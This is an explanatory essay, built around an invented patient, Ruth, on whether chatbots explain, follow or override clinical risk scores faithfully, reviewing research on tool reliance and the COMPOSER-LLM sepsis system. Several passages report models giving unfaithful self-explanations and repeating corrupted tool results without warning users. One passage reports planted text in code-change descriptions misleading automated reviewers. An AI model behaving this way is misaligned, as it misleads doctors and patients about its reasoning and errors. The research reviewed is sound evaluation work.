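If the chatbot lowers Ruth's risk from 9% to 6% because of her walking, even a perfect account of the SHAP values explains only the 9%, which her doctor may never see. The model's average prediction and the SHAP contributions add up to 9%, but the screen shows 6%, so 3 percentage points are unexplained. Software could easily check for this gap every time.

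The missing 3 points came from the language model, and its own explanation is often the only account of them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that language models generate such self-explanations by the same process as their answers, without separate information about how they reached those answers.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open language models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and licence expiries, and asked each model whether each input had a positive, neutral or negative effect. They compared the answers with the model's SHAP values, which estimate each input's effect on its prediction and took about 440 queries per case to calculate on the loan data. When the models gave a rationale, their answers matched the SHAP values for 29–57% of inputs, and guessing would have matched a third. The SHAP values of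 the language models and of a conventional risk model agreed on direction for only 55–60% of inputs, so the reasons for one model's prediction can't be used to explain the other's.

This test was harsh because the researchers asked about each input in general, not about a particular prediction. Larger models do better when they explain single decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own decisions help predict what it will do in similar cases. Still, about 7% of explanations from leading models, and 15% from small ones, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

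A counterfactual check applies the same idea to an override. The tester deletes the sentence in Ruth's notes about walking and runs the chatbot again. If the score returns to 9%, the sentence influenced the override, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If it stays at 6%, walking was not the deciding reason, even if the chatbot's explanation said it was.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses this test in reverse, by inserting a detail, and rewards the model for mentioning the detail if and only if it changed the decision. The measure of faithfulness over many cases is the correlation between whether the detail changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose a tester inserts a detail into 100 notes and the decision changes in 20 of them. If the explanation mentions the detail in 15 of those 20 cases and in 20 of the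 other 80, the correlation is 0.42. A model that mentioned every detail in every explanation would never omit one that changed the decision, but its mentions would not show which details mattered.

The check can miss a real influence when either of two details is enough to change the score. If Ruth's notes also described a healthy diet, the chatbot might lower her score to 6% with either sentence alone, so deleting only the one about walking would leave the score the same. Testers would have to delete such details together as well as separately.

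## When a language model is given a score, does it follow it?

A tester can delete the sentence about walking from Ruth's notes to see whether her exercise changed the chatbot's answer. The tester can also leave the notes alone and change the score that the chatbot receives. The chatbot should report 9% if that is what the equations return, but question the number if a software fault changes it to 2%. It can therefore fail by discarding a correct score or by accepting a corrupted one.

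A correct score here is the number the risk model returns when it is given the right inputs and runs as designed. The score can be correct whether or not Ruth later has a heart attack.

### Why an agreement rate is not enough

Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 scores, of which 90 are correct and 10 are corrupted.

| | A follows | A does not follow | B follows | B does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
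| 90 correct scores | 90 | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 10 corrupted scores | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose two chatbots are each given risk scores for 100 cases, 10 of them corrupted, and both agree with the score in 90 cases. Chatbot A rejects only the 10 corrupted scores, while chatbot B rejects 10 correct scores and accepts all 10 corrupted ones. A third chatbot that copied every score would reach 100% agreement and still repeat the 10 errors. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, therefore measure agreement separately for correct and incorrect suggestions.

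Even two rates can mislead, because a model may reach the right answer without using the tool. Roy, Rashid and Mia checked for this in a small pilot with four Claude models and 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images (*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, 2026). Each model first answered from the image alone and could then call a tool, which returned a true finding in one run and a false one in another.

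Claude Opus 5 abandoned only 1 of its 13 correct answers when the tool was wrong. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because in 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false. It had got five of the 18 wrong unaided, so a correct tool could have helped, but it seems to have mostly ignored the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the tool too readily, abandoning 15 of 18 correct answers.

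### Discarding a correct result

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models that write and run Python code while working on mathematics problems. One problem asked for the square of the shortest distance from a curve to the origin. The model's own reasoning gave 18 and its code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18.

The researchers had a language model sort more than 32,000 solutions. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong ones contained a conflict between the reasoning and the code, and in over half of those conflicts the model that wrote the solution kept to its reasoning. Cases where the code was right and the model ignored it made up at least 15% of errors for each of four models on each of four datasets.

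That 15% is a share of errors, so the share of correct results that models ignore could be much lower. For example, a model that solves 80 problems out of 100 and ignores a correct result in 3 of its 20 failures reaches 15%, but it has discarded perhaps 3 correct results in 83. The study also relied on a language model's labels and tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters. Still, the problem isn't limited to mathematics. *ToolFailBench* (2026) counts ignored results separately from skipped tools and invented outputs, and the best of its 19 models used tools without any of these failures 86% of the time.

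Some distrust was justified, because the models had written the code themselves and could have taken a wrong approach that gave a wrong result. Xu and Ji's remedy is to have the model trust a result only if it assigned high probability to the code as it wrote it. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, but accuracy fell when the researchers set the probability threshold so low that the model trusted every result. Ruth's chatbot has less reason to doubt the calculation, since other people wrote and tested the PREVENT equations, but it may still have good reason to doubt the inputs.

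### Accepting a wrong result

Yang, Song and colleagues tested the opposite error in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026). They gave 14 models a web search, a code executor or a second language model that summarised documents, and altered what the tool returned. In the search test, they put a plausible wrong answer into the results, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. In the code test, which had 300 arithmetic problems, they multiplied or divided the result by between 1.01 and 2 and reversed its sign in half the cases.

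The researchers also asked each question three times without tools, and counted a model as able to answer it if the model was right at least twice. On questions a model could answer, wrong search results displaced the right answer 56.4% of the time on average, and wrong code results 33.5%. The rate for code ranged from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer to 60.2% for GPT-5.4 nano. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, took only a search test, and their rates were between 33% and 40%.

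The average for code may understate the danger with risk scores, because a reversed sign is easy to notice and a corrupted probability would rarely be negative. When the sign stayed the same, the models adopted about half of the wrong results. They were also more easily misled about logarithms and exponentials, which many risk equations use, than about addition.

Models often repeated wrong results even when they had noticed a problem. When two Qwen reasoning models reported a wrong code result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of cases and contained the correct number in 64–73%. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated wrong search or code results warned the user. Kawada and Kellis found the same pattern in logic problems, where models adopted 93–100% of the invalid answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

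Kawada and Kellis also found that a wrong suggestion is more persuasive when the model already considers it likely. If that applies to risk scores, a model would be less likely to catch a wrong score of 6% caused by a missed smoking history than one of 60% caused by a software bug, because 6% looks about right for a woman like Ruth.

Whether a score is too low or too high may also matter. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models code and an analysis program's notes on it, and had them look for security flaws. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the check and found it. The medical equivalent of a false assurance is a score that is too low, which could keep a patient from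 treatment. Nobody has shown that chatbots accept low scores more readily than high ones, but it would be worth testing first.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it has been misled. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how confident a small model was on questions it got wrong. Training it to use web search raised its average confidence on one set of factual questions from 88% to 95%. Training it to use code lowered its confidence on one set of mathematics problems from 97% to 89%. The researchers class calculators with code, so a risk calculator might also lower confidence, but 89% is still far too high for answers that were all wrong.

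Telling models to be careful helped only a little. When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, adoption of wrong code results fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, with no loss of accuracy when the tool was right. Liu and Gao had a model check each of the tool's claims in a separate step and then displayed the refuted ones. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but a second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

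Checks built into the software around the model may help more. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the tools that clinical agents use to read and update records. The agents failed in 32–68% of these runs, on tasks they completed when the tools worked. Software that verified what the tools returned improved their results by 14–47 percentage points. None of the injected faults was a wrong risk score.

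### Which error to expect with a risk score

The findings of the mathematics study and the corrupted-tools study are compatible, because they cover different rows of the table and one model can make both errors. Neither study tested risk scores. Their problems had definite answers that the models could often work out unaided, whereas a language model usually can't calculate Ruth's PREVENT score reliably without help. It therefore has little basis for rejecting a correct 9% or noticing that a 6% is corrupted. This suggests that models will accept wrong scores more often than they reject correct ones, though that is an inference from other kinds of tool use.

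A blanket rule to believe the tool would not suit every system. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) compared the answers that models gave from memory with those they gave using tools. The two differed on 14% of questions for GPT-4o and on 83% for a small Llama model. When GPT-4o's answers differed, the tool-based answer was right about half the time and the answer from memory about a fifth of the time. For QwQ, the answer from memory was right six times as often as the tool-based one. These models are old, and their tool-based answers include errors they made in using the tools. Ruth's chatbot can make the same kind of error when it fills in her smoking status.

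### What moves the answer when the score stays the same

A chatbot might follow Ruth's 9% when it sees only the number, but depart from it when her notes or her doctor add something else. Several studies test such influences, but none of them gave the model a validated score.

Irrelevant details are one influence. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models for the hospitalisation risk of each of 50 invented psychiatric patients. They started with 15 relevant facts, then added as many as 50 that should hardly matter, such as eye colour, pet preference and a liking for chocolate. They also worded the request in four ways.

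According to the paper's abstract, the effects were significant for all models and prompts, but the detailed results are more mixed. GPT-4o mini's estimates moved further from their starting point as details accumulated under all four wordings, and Llama 3.3's did so under three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the effect under two, but one of those results missed the study's stricter threshold for multiple tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant effect under most wordings. All four models had to produce their own estimates without being given a score, so they might be steadier if given one, such as 9%.

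Confident statements from an apparent expert had a larger effect. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a 2026 study of ten models and 400 exam questions. On the 200 text questions, average accuracy was 84.8%. It fell to 63.7% when the prompt contained a misleading expert-like statement, and to 80.4% when it contained a prominent but misleading fact. On the 200 questions with images, the expert-like statement cut accuracy from 59.5% to 14.6%. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so the models must often have been following the statement. Two kinds of warning in the prompt recovered only part of the loss.

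It is less clear whether a model would favor a doctor's opinion over a calculator's score. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) finds that the same opinion shifts a model's answers more when the prompt attributes it to human experts than to friends or other language models. In Roy and Rashid's pilot, Claude Opus 5 abandoned 10 of 13 correct answers when a false finding was quoted from a radiologist, and 1 of 13 when it came from the tool. But the quotation was ordinary text and the tool's finding was structured data, so the format may explain some of the difference.

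Yang and Song's team found the reverse for arithmetic. Six models adopted 40.2% of wrong results when the code executor returned them, but 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) found both tendencies in the same eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. When asked directly, the models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. The researchers then showed them ten heart disease predictions by a cardiologist and ten by an algorithm, with the outcomes, and asked them to bet on one of the two predictors. The models chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, although each was the better predictor in half the trials. A chatbot's claim that it defers to doctors is therefore weak evidence that it will.

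A doctor may also question the model's answer by saying, "Are you sure? She looks very fit." Someone who is 80% sure of one of two answers, and hears the opposite from a source that is right 80% of the time, should become 50% sure. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared a language model's changes in confidence with such calculations. Opposing advice changed the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, and supporting advice about 1.1 times as much. The study used single pieces of advice, so it doesn't show what happens when a user keeps insisting.

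Text in the record can have a similar effect, whether someone planted it or copied it forward. The evidence comes mainly from software security, where Liu and Gao describe two conflicting results. In one study, carefully written descriptions of code changes caused automated reviewers to miss 32 of 33 real flaws. In another, misleading comments inside the code had no significant effect on leading models across 100 samples. A line such as "cardiac risk reviewed, low" in Ruth's notes could have the same effect as the descriptions in the first study, but that is an untested guess.

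### Changing the supplied risk

A direct test would give a language model a validated risk score, change only that score, and measure how much the answer changes. A literature search found no study that does this. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes a related experiment in which three models had access to a simulator that predicts how sepsis patients will respond to treatment. Access alone did not consistently improve the models' decisions, but the researchers did not vary the predictions to test whether the models followed them.

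Zeng and Zhang (2026) ran the closest test of this question in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. Using the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to estimate each patient's chance of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. The prompt included an earlier risk estimate, which they set to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% while keeping the patient's current data the same.

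Raising the supplied estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's answer by 26 percentage points on average. If the model had copied the estimate, its answer would have risen by 80 points. In about 30% of cases, at least one increase in the supplied estimate led to a lower answer. Results were similar in a second group of patients, with a different outcome to predict.

The model's own judgement added very little here, so there was little reason for it to move only partway towards the supplied number. Without the earlier estimate, its AUROC was 0.545, close to guessing, and its Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If a model like this were given a well-calibrated risk of 10%, had its own estimate of 50%, and gave the supplied number a third of the weight, it would report about 37%.

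A language model might give a validated score more weight than it gave the number in Zeng and Zhang's study. They presented that number as the model's own previous assessment, which a good forecaster should be willing to drop as a patient's condition changes. A larger language model could respond differently, as could one given a prompt that named the risk model and described its validation.

A test of whether a model follows a score would need to vary the size of the score, not just whether it is shown. In one probe reported in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded a piece of creative writing after seeing an earlier mark. Its own marks shifted when it saw the earlier mark, but they were almost the same whether that mark was 1.0 or 3.9. A tester who only compared results with and without a score could mistake that shift for following the score.

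## When does an override improve on the score?

A language model that departs from a correctly calculated score may be right about the patient. The risk model uses only its own inputs, and the notes can contain a fact that matters more than all of them. Suppose Ruth's notes include a letter about a heart attack she had abroad in May, which nobody at the clinic entered as a diagnosis. The PREVENT equations apply only to people who have never had a heart attack, so the 9% is no longer a valid estimate of her risk. A chatbot that reported the 9% without comment would mislead her doctor.

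### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of such a fact in his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. An equation uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the 90% estimate, because a broken leg makes the trip very unlikely. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare.

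This override also meets the break-even condition for the Brier score. Changing 90% to 0% improves the prediction if fewer than 45% of the people in that situation go to the cinema, and the share must be far lower among people with newly broken legs. "He looked tired at lunch" is new information too, but most tired professors with a 90% forecast probably still go, so the same change would make the prediction worse.

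Meehl was answering psychologists who thought that group statistics were of little use for understanding individuals. Gordon Allport, for example, argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. That is a reason to read the individual's file, but it doesn't show that the reader can use the file to make a more accurate estimate than 80%.

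*LLM-Enhanced, Data-Driven Personalized and Equitable Clinician Scheduling* (Jha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses a broken-leg rule when planning doctors' shifts at a pain clinic. A conventional model estimates the chance that a doctor is available on a given day, say 92%. A small language model then reads any note for that day. If the doctor is away according to the note, the software sets the chance to zero. Otherwise it keeps the 92%.

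Suppose that in 100 such forecasts of 92%, eight of the doctors are away and the notes mention five of those absences. Setting those five forecasts to zero cuts the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.031. Raising the other 95 to their observed rate of 97% would lower it by only another 0.002. But each available doctor whom the language model wrongly marks as away adds about 0.01 to the score, so four misread notes would cancel almost the whole improvement.

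Jha and colleagues didn't measure how much the rule contributed to their schedules. They also tested it on synthetic data, with notes that other language models had written.

### When people override scores

Most overrides rest on evidence much less clear than a broken leg. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes an early study of 14 counsellors who predicted students' grades. Eleven were less accurate than a regression equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly. When the counsellors saw the equation's prediction first, they still tended to do worse than the equation, though the difference was only borderline significant. Seeing the prediction helped the weaker counsellors, who then did as well as the good ones.

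In 1984, Leli and Filskov studied the diagnosis of brain damage from intelligence tests. A statistical rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians got 58% right on their own and 75% when they also saw the rule's answer, so they would have done better by always following the rule.

Having more information hasn't usually been enough for clinicians to beat a formula. By Meehl's later count, they clearly did better in only 8 of 136 comparisons, although they often had facts the formula lacked.

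Some people improve on a score when they override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined American judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it. The paper found suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events. The emergency doctors in Alur and colleagues' study also added information that a risk score lacked.

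People therefore seem to treat too many cases as exceptions to the score. A language model could easily do the same, because a long medical record nearly always contains something unusual.

### COMPOSER-LLM and sepsis alarms

The best evidence that a language model can improve on a risk model comes from two emergency departments in San Diego. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early antibiotics can save lives. The hospitals already used COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis but raises many false alarms. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model that reads the notes when COMPOSER's score is uncertain. The combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, works as follows:

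1. Every hour, COMPOSER uses the patient's laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, existing illnesses and medications to score the risk of sepsis in the next four hours.
2. A score of 0.75 or more triggers an alarm directly. A score below 0.5 triggers nothing.
3. For scores in between, software searches the notes for passages about each of some 50 signs, such as fever or low blood pressure. The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, says whether each sign is present. It answers three times, and the majority answer counts.
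4. Separate calculators use these signs to work out the likelihood of 19 conditions, which are severe sepsis and 18 others that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis.
5. The system raises an alarm if severe sepsis is among the five likeliest conditions and the language model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The language model never produces a probability of sepsis. The researchers adjusted the weight of each sign to fit the outcomes of patients from September 2023, then tested the system on patients from the next three months.

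They also tested it prospectively on new patients in May and June 2024, in "silent mode", so the staff didn't see the alarms. In the table, positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that were correct, and sensitivity is the share of septic patients for whom the system raised an alarm.

| System | PPV, 2023 | Sensitivity, 2023 | PPV, 2024 | Sensitivity, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone, alarm at 0.6 | 22.6% | 72.9% | 25.1% | 70.8% |
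| With a calculator for sepsis only | 31.9% | 72.1% | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| With all 19 conditions ranked | 52.9% | 72.1% | 58.2% | 70.8% |
| Language model asked directly about sepsis | 35.1% | 34.4% | not reported | not reported |

In the 2023 data, the full system reduced false alarms from about 3.4 per correct alarm to 0.9, with little change in sensitivity. The results were similar in 2024, when some notes were still incomplete at the time of prediction.

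In the notes-only baseline (last row), the language model read the notes and classified the patient as having sepsis or not, and that classification decided the alarms for scores between 0.5 and 0.75. It missed far more cases than the full system, which used the same model and notes. The model was evidently better at finding individual signs than at making the diagnosis. Scores of 0.75 or more still triggered alarms directly in the baseline, so they can account for at most 34.4 points of sensitivity. More than half of the cases that the full system caught must therefore have come from the uncertain band.

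### Why 52.9% is probably too high

The way the researchers counted alarms favours the full system. They counted an alarm as correct if the patient had sepsis and it was among the top five conditions, but they counted a false alarm only if sepsis ranked first for a patient who didn't have it.

Suppose a man scores 0.6, and the calculators rank sepsis third, behind heart failure and pulmonary embolism. If the notes also suggest a bacterial infection, the system raises an alarm. The study counts that alarm as correct if he develops sepsis, but doesn't count it as a false alarm if he doesn't. Nurses would see the alarm either way, so the share of correct alarms on a real ward would probably be lower than 52.9%.

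The version with only a sepsis calculator doesn't rank conditions, so it can't benefit from this counting rule. It raised PPV from 22.6% to 31.9%, a smaller but more certain improvement. The further rise to 52.9% may come partly from comparing sepsis with other illnesses and partly from the counting rule, but the published figures don't separate the two.

The study included only patients whose COMPOSER score exceeded 0.5 at least once. Its sensitivity figures therefore leave out septic patients who never scored that high, even though both systems would have missed them.

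Some of the false alarms may have been useful. Two doctors on the research team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alarm went off. The paper's abstract overstates this finding by saying that these patients "had bacterial infections".

### What happened after the system went live

The hospitals began using COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. A conference abstract, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), compares 2,539 alerts from the 20 months before the change with 1,978 from the eight months after it. Clinicians selected "no infection suspected" in response to 25–30% of alerts before the change and 18–22% after it. This drop was significant after adjustment for seasonal effects, patients' other illnesses and how busy the departments were. The median time to antibiotics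 fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but that difference was not significant.

This is encouraging because clinicians are more likely to act on alarms they find credible. But their answers are opinions given at the time of the alert, and other changes at the hospitals could have affected them. The counts also work out to about 127 alerts a month before the change and 247 after it. That is odd for a system meant to reduce false alarms, unless the counting method or the number of patients also changed.

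Neither study shows that adding the language model saved lives. The evidence on deaths concerns COMPOSER alone, before the language model was added. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 septic patients between January 2021 and April 2023 and found a 17% relative reduction in hospital deaths from sepsis after COMPOSER was introduced.

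Better alarms also don't make the score a calibrated probability. When COMPOSER was used alone, only about a quarter of its alarms at 0.6 or above were correct, so a score of 0.6 didn't mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Shashikumar and colleagues chose the band from 0.5 to 0.75 because PPV there was low and nearly constant, so a higher score within the band was little help in identifying who had sepsis.

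The language model now divides the patients who score 0.6 into those who get an alarm and those who don't. The two groups must have quite different rates of sepsis but still have the same score. The study reports no Brier score or calibration curve, so a doctor who wants to tell a family how likely sepsis is can't get that number from the system.

### A second opinion on the same facts

COMPOSER-LLM had an obvious source of new information in the notes. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, tested a language model without that advantage. They trained XGBoost to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, then gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the same 50 facts about each patient as text. They also showed it four solved examples. The results for 300 patients were:

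| Who was right | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 196 | 65.3% |
| XGBoost only | 51 | 17.0% |
| Language model only | 9 | 3.0% |
| Neither | 44 | 14.7% |

XGBoost and the language model gave different predictions for 60 patients, and XGBoost was right about 51 of them. Using the language model's prediction in all 60 cases would have lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 68.3%. Choosing the correct prediction each time would have raised it to 85.3%, but the language model's stated confidence didn't help with that choice, because it averaged about 94% for both easy and hard cases.

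The researchers suggest that the language model adds value where XGBoost is unsure, but their evidence for this is thin:

- For the 105 patients where XGBoost was most confident, it was right about 104 and the language model about 68.
- For the 160 in the middle, XGBoost was right about 117 and the language model about 118.
- For the 35 where XGBoost was least confident, it was right about 26 and the language model about 19.

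The language model never led XGBoost by more than one patient, and it fell behind again where XGBoost's confidence was lowest. A simple rule that chose between the models by confidence did no better than XGBoost alone.

A separate model was somewhat better than the language model's own confidence at predicting when the language model would be right (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.53). It used XGBoost's confidence and the differences between the inputs that XGBoost and the language model rated as important.

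The study also found what Dasula and colleagues call "shallow adoption". In one version, they gave the language model no solved examples but listed the five inputs that had most influenced XGBoost's prediction, and whether each had raised or lowered it. When the language model listed its own reasons, the direction it gave matched XGBoost's for 99.9% of the inputs that appeared on both lists, up from 60%. Its accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%, about what guessing would achieve.

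A chatbot could likewise repeat the reasons behind Ruth's 9% PREVENT score and still reach an unrelated conclusion, so agreement about the reasons is poor evidence that the chatbot took the score into account when overriding it. When the researchers supplied both the reasons and the solved examples, accuracy rose to 75.3%, still below XGBoost's.

A larger model would probably do better than Qwen 2.5 7B, which is small and dates from 2024. Half the patients in the sample from which the 300 were drawn had kidney injury, far more than in an ordinary hospital population, so the percentages wouldn't apply to a typical ward. The language model saw no notes, so it couldn't find a decisive fact that the score had left out. The study therefore tests whether a second reading of the same facts helps, and here it almost never did.

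### How good are language models' own probabilities?

When the chatbot changes Ruth's 9% to 6%, it relies on its own estimate of her risk. Such estimates did badly in early tests. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a conventional model at predicting who would leave hospital within 24 hours and who would go from the emergency department to intensive care.

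| Model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier score | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional model | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |

GPT-4's Brier score for predicting discharge was slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% for every patient. GPT-3.5's Brier score of 0.060 for intensive care looks good only because few patients need intensive care, and the model's ranking of patients by risk was close to chance. GPT-4 ranked these patients better, but its Brier score was much worse.

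Newer models come closer to conventional ones. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used answers about anxiety and other symptoms to predict which Chinese students would reach the cutoff on a depression questionnaire. They tested three small commercial models with reasoning switched off, then tested the best two versions on a final group of 2,258 students. The last column below shows how often students reached the cutoff when a model put their chance at 50%, calculated from the study's calibration intercepts.

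| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Actual rate at a stated 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.835 | 0.147 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.808 | 0.160 | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.820 | 0.167 | 28% |
| Logistic regression | 0.832 | 0.179 | 23% |

Predicting the average rate of 27.9% for every student would have scored 0.201, so both language models produced useful estimates. But both overstated the risk considerably. Logistic regression overstated it even more, probably because the researchers trained it to give extra weight to the less common outcome.

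The comparison was a little unfair to the language models, because the researchers had recalibrated XGBoost on earlier students but had not recalibrated the language models. Gemini's calibration slope was 1.00, so its error was almost entirely a constant shift on the log-odds scale. A hospital or university with a few hundred known outcomes could correct most of that shift.

Recalibration wouldn't fix inconsistent answers. When the researchers sent GPT-5.4-mini the same questions ten times, its estimates fell on both sides of 50% for 23.6% of the students, compared with 1.5% for Gemini. This happened to all 47 students whose typical GPT estimate was within five points of 50%. Setting the temperature to zero didn't clearly help. If a model like this overrode scores near a treatment threshold, some patients' treatment would depend on which run the doctor saw.

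The outcome here was a questionnaire result rather than a diagnosis, and it overlapped with the questions used to predict it. Predicting heart attacks from a medical record could be harder.

Training on known outcomes can improve calibration. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small medical language models on hospital notes. Their method penalises confident mistakes and pulls each estimate towards the event rate among patients with similar notes. For one model, BioGPT, the Brier score for death within 30 days fell from 0.064 with ordinary training to 0.038, while the AUROC barely changed (0.881 to 0.890). Brier scores improved on the other four tasks too.

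Some of that gain may come from undoing a bias in the ordinary training, which gave extra weight to rare outcomes. Training a model this way also requires many patients with known outcomes, and the result is a new risk model that needs its own validation.

Language models have a clearer advantage when data are scarce. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 outperformed conventional methods on average when fewer than 50 patients were available for training. The models could draw on general medical knowledge, and their advantage depended on describing the medical context in the prompt. The researchers, who work for a company called TinyPred, measured ranking and classification but not calibration. Their result is most relevant to rare diseases, where there may be no validated score to override. It gives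 little support for overriding PREVENT, which is based on data from millions of people.

### Conditions that favour an override

The sepsis and kidney studies suggest that an override mainly needs new information to improve on the score. In the San Diego sepsis study, the language model read notes that COMPOSER didn't use, while the one in the kidney study reread XGBoost's own inputs. Ruth's uncoded heart attack is the most useful kind of new information because it shows that the score doesn't apply to her. Her daily walks are a weaker reason to override the score, because her blood pressure and cholesterol may already reflect some of their benefit.

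A language model is also more useful when it reports a finding and a separate system determines how much weight the finding gets. Mixtral did much better at listing signs than at diagnosing sepsis, and the calculators that weighed those signs had been fitted to real outcomes. In Ruth's clinic, the chatbot could report "heart attack in May, according to a hospital letter" and show the doctor the letter. Ordinary code would then withdraw the 9% under a rule the clinic had approved in advance. The chatbot wouldn't have to choose a new number, and its stated confidence wouldn't matter.

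It makes sense to limit overrides to cases where the score performs poorly. Of XGBoost's 105 most confident predictions, 104 were correct, so overriding them could fix only one error and could introduce many. The San Diego team let the language model act only on scores between 0.5 and 0.75, which also prevented it from cancelling alarms for the patients with the highest scores.

Numerical adjustments also need outcomes that arrive soon enough to correct them. Sepsis usually appears within hours or days, so a hospital can find out within months whether its overrides are helping. Ruth's clinic would have to wait ten years. For long-term risks like hers, there is a reasonable case for letting a language model point out that a score doesn't apply, but very little for letting it choose a different one.

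## How does a written explanation change what people decide?

Ruth's doctor makes the final decision about tablets, and an explanation can change that decision without changing her 9% risk score. A clear, confident explanation will probably make the doctor trust the score more, which helps if the score is sound but does harm if the chatbot has entered the wrong smoking status.

### Greater trust and better-placed trust

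A useful explanation makes people more likely to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. A merely persuasive explanation makes them more likely to accept both, which adds to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

Average accuracy can hide the difference. In this invented example, doctors make 1,000 diagnoses using software whose advice is right 900 times and wrong 100 times.

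| What the doctors see | Correct diagnoses when the advice is right (of 900) | Correct diagnoses when the advice is wrong (of 100) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Advice alone | 765 | 50 | 815 |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 828 | 30 | 858 |
| Advice with an explanation they can check | 792 | 65 | 857 |

Compared with advice alone, each explanation adds just over 40 correct diagnoses overall. But when the advice is wrong, the persuasive explanation leads to 20 more wrong diagnoses than advice alone, while the checkable explanation leads to 15 fewer. The two explanations would look equal in a study that reported only the totals.

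The two explanations would no longer look equal if the software got worse. If its advice were right only 600 times in 1,000 and the doctors reacted to it in the same way, they would make 788 correct diagnoses with the checkable explanation and 672 with the persuasive one. The second figure is lower than the 700 they would make without advice.

### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of right and wrong advice separately. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image classifier's advice to them was right for ten of the photographs and wrong for two.

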